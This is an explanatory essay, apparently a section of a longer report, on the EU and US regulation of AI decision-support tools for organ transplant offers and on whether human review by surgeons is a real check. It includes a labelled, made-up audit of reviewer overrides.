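In the EU, software is a medical device if its maker intends it for a medical purpose, such as predicting the course of a disease. Its risk class depends on how much harm a wrong decision could do. Software that informs treatment decisions is normally at least in class IIa, and is in class III if a wrong decision could cause death. A notified body, which is an independent organisation appointed by national authorities, must assess software in class IIa or above before it is sold.

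A tool that advises a surgeon to accept or refuse a heart would almost certainly need this assessment. A tool that predicts which hospital will accept the heart may not, because it forecasts what clinicians will do and doesn't recommend a treatment.

American law starts from a similarly broad definition but makes an exception for some decision support. Under the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, software falls outside the definition of a device if it meets four conditions:

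- It doesn't analyse medical images or signals.
- It displays or analyses medical information.
- It supports or gives recommendations to a health professional, not to a patient.
- The professional can independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that they don't have to rely mainly on the software.

The first condition excludes the model that Ram and colleagues trained on CT scans of donor lungs. The last condition is the hardest for most other AI tools to meet.

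The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) explains the conditions in *Clinical Decision Support Software*, guidance it revised in January 2026. It advises developers to describe in plain language what the software is for, what data it needs, how it reaches a recommendation, and how they tested it. The software should also flag missing or unusual patient data. The revision relaxed the FDA's approach to software that offers a single recommendation when only one option makes clinical sense. That change probably won't apply to software for organ offers, since the surgeon can nearly always choose between accepting and waiting.

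### Is half an hour long enough?

The FDA doesn't apply the exemption to software for time-critical decisions, because a clinician in a hurry may be unable to review the basis of the advice. It doesn't define "time-critical" in minutes, and its usual examples are emergencies such as a stroke, where the patient is in immediate danger. A patient waiting for a kidney is usually at home and fairly stable, but the surgeon may have only 30 minutes to give a final answer.

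Whether that is enough depends on how much the surgeon can do beforehand. With Pollack and colleagues' readable rules, for example, a surgeon could study a rule about donor age and biopsy results during the day. When an offer arrives at 3 am, they would only have to check that the donor's details are right and that the rule makes sense for this patient, which might take five minutes.

A surgeon can't work through a forest of 1,000 decision trees in half an hour, or even in a week. The screen could list the most important factors, and the surgeon can check the inputs and compare the answer with their own opinion. These checks are useful, but they don't really let the surgeon review how the tool got from the inputs to the answer.

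A simple tool that surgeons have studied in advance has a reasonable case for the exemption. The case is weak for a complex tool that they first see during the call. Hospitals may still be able to use a tool that fails the test, but the FDA regulates it as a device, and the developer may have to show the agency evidence before selling it.

Under this arrangement, the clinician's check replaces the regulator's. EASA takes a similar approach to AI tools that aviation organisations use in their own work. These tools may not need formal qualification if someone fully and independently verifies their output, but they do if people rely on the output without that check. Both approaches are sensible if the check is real, but if it's a formality, the tool is used without either formal review or an effective human check.

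### What Article 14 asks of the human

The EU's AI Act has a separate set of duties for "high-risk" systems, and Article 14 covers human oversight. The developer must build oversight measures into the system or specify measures for the organisation that uses it. According to VDE, a German engineering association, the people in charge must be able to:

- understand what the system can and can't do
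- monitor it while it is running
- avoid automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse the output
- intervene or stop the system.

The Act itself is weaker on automation bias, since it only requires that overseers can remain aware of it. A hospital could meet that requirement by briefly covering the bias in a training course. Under a separate article, the organisation using the system must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. But Article 14 sets no minimum share of errors that reviewers must catch, and nobody has to show that decisions are better with a reviewer than without one.

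The Act applies these duties directly to medical devices, but mostly through the sector's own law in aviation. An AI medical device that a notified body must assess is also a high-risk AI system, so its developer must meet both the Act and the medical device rules, usually in one joint assessment. In aviation, Article 108 requires EU lawmakers to take the high-risk requirements into account when they write the sector's rules, which is why EASA made its 2025 proposal. A hospital will therefore deal with Article 14 directly, while an air navigation provider will mostly deal with EASA's version of it.

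The starting dates for the high-risk duties changed in July 2026. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, 2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The later date is for AI in products that already have their own safety laws, including medical devices. Documents written before the change, such as the transplant society's position paper from April, give the old date of 2 August 2027.

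### What the European transplant society recommends

The European Society for Organ Transplantation set out its position in Kourounis, Gilbert and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping the Future of AI in Organ Transplantation*. The working group included clinicians, data scientists, ethicists and transplant recipients. They refined the text in discussion until they agreed, without a formal vote. Its five recommendations are that:

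1. Clinicians who supply data should make sure that the data are accurate, complete, secure and free from selection bias.
2. Clinicians should know the international guidelines on AI ethics and how their patients' data will be protected.
3. Clinicians should make sure that tools in routine use have regulatory approval.
4. Transplant professionals should understand a tool's purpose, its data, its strengths and its limits, as far as their role requires.
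5. Professionals, recipients and the public should take part at every stage of development.

This advice is reasonable, but four of the five recommendations rely on clinicians to do the work. Nobody can fully follow the first, because careful data entry can't supply the missing outcomes of refused organs.

Kourounis and colleagues make their more demanding requests in the discussion, where they want studies to report calibration, results for different groups of patients, tests on outside data, and how the researchers handled missing values. They think the most convincing basis for trust is real-world evidence that a tool improves outcomes or decisions. They also warn that when a tool is wrong, an explanation can make clinicians more confident and their decisions worse. If so, a developer who adds explanations to satisfy a regulator should test whether they help.

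The society cannot enforce any of this. Its influence will probably come through hospitals and journals, which can refuse tools or papers that lack the evidence.

### What early studies should report about users

DECIDE-AI is one of the guidelines that Kourounis and colleagues want transplant researchers to follow. Vasey, Nagendran and colleagues published it in 2022 for the stage between tests on past records and large trials, when a few clinicians first use an AI tool with real patients. Researchers need to find out then how people use the tool, because a large trial would waste money if everyone ignored it. The guideline has 17 items specific to AI and ten that would apply to most clinical studies.

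Several of them concern the users. Researchers should report:

- how they recruited the users, and how experienced those users were
- what training the users had
- when the output appeared, and who made the final decision
- how often people used the tool, and whether they used it as intended
- how often they agreed with it, and why they departed from it or changed their minds
- how easy it was to use, and whether people got better with practice.

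If a report on the UNOS pilot programmes followed DECIDE-AI, it would have to describe how much each clinician used the predictions and whether any clinician changed a decision because of them. Readers could then better judge whether the predictions caused the rise in acceptance.

DECIDE-AI is a reporting guideline, so it doesn't set a standard that a tool must meet. Researchers could follow every item and report that surgeons had ignored the tool completely. The paper would still be useful, because it would show that the developer needed to change something before starting a large trial.

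### A reviewer who can't correct the tool

All of these rules assume that a person can catch the tool's mistakes. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Ben Green (2022) examines 41 policies and argues that people mostly can't provide the oversight such policies require. Worse, he argues, requiring oversight makes a flawed tool look safe enough to use. When something goes wrong, the blame can fall on the person overseeing the tool rather than on the agency that bought it or the company that built it.

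The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which monitors how EU institutions use personal data, has made similar criticisms. EDPS (2025) lists several wrong assumptions about oversight, including that operators have the authority to decide, that they have suitable ways to override the system, and that people and machines work better together.

Green was writing about governments, and a transplant surgeon has far more expertise and authority than many of the officials he had in mind. A surgeon can refuse any organ but may not know when to do so. In the Berlin study of kidney patients, doctors had all the time and authority they needed, but their predictions were no better with the tool than without it.

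The question of who is to blame for a mistake arises in both fields. EASA considers that accountability at Levels 1 and 2 stays as it is today, so the user remains responsible. Yet in the 1994 experiment by Layton and colleagues, the software changed which parts of the weather the pilots looked at. If pilots miss a storm because the screen drew their attention elsewhere, it seems unfair to blame only them. EASA accepts that "simply placing a human 'in the loop' is not enough", and wants authorities to ask whether the human role is realistic.

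The usual response is to train people better. EDPS (2026) recommends exercises based on known failures, along with training on automation bias. The exercises are probably more useful. If a tool that ignores traffic sends a pilot to a full airport in an exercise, the pilot will remember to ask about traffic, whereas nobody can work out which recommendation to doubt from a general warning about over-reliance. Kourounis and colleagues also suggest regular practice with the AI switched off, so that clinicians keep the skills they need to disagree with it. None of this training helps with types of failure that nobody has seen yet.

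**Time to decide.** A regulator could require developers to measure how long a review takes. Suppose surgeons in a simulation need 12 minutes on average to find a wrong biopsy result behind a recommendation, but have only five minutes left after the phone calls. Their review could not be relied on to catch the error. The network could allow more time, but the kidney would spend longer on ice. Simplifying the tool, or letting surgeons study it before any offer arrives, would often be better. If neither works, the developer should have to prove that the tool is safe even if the surgeon misses its errors.

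**Audits of overrides.** An organisation can also check whether its reviewers do any good. In a made-up audit of 200 yes-or-no recommendations, the tool was right 180 times and wrong 20 times:

| | Tool right | Tool wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewer followed it | 162 | 14 |
| Reviewer overrode it | 18 | 6 |
| Total | 180 | 20 |

The reviewer had the power to override recommendations, and did so for 30% of the wrong ones and 10% of the right ones, so they could partly tell the two apart. But they corrected 6 errors and introduced 18, which lowered accuracy from 90% to 84%. A reviewer like this could meet every requirement on VDE's list, except perhaps correct interpretation, and still make the decisions worse.

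Under the stricter standard in EDPS (2025), oversight is effective only if it has a "tangible, positive impact on outcomes". The reviewer in the example does not meet this standard. ICO's *Human review*, part of an audit toolkit from the UK's data protection regulator, warns that a review may not be meaningful without structured testing. It also asks for reviewers with the knowledge, authority and independence to challenge a decision.

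An airline could run this kind of audit on its delay forecasts every month, but a transplant centre couldn't complete it for kidneys that were never transplanted. The centre would have to test its surgeons on old offers with known outcomes, including some where the tool was wrong.

Green argues that before an agency uses an algorithm, it should have to justify the choice and produce evidence that the planned oversight works, and that the public should be able to examine both. A hospital or aviation authority that relies on human review as a safeguard would then have to test the reviewers as well as the software. That would be expensive, and small transplant centres might need to share the work. But if human review can't pass such a test, regulators shouldn't accept it as a reason to ask for less evidence about the tool.
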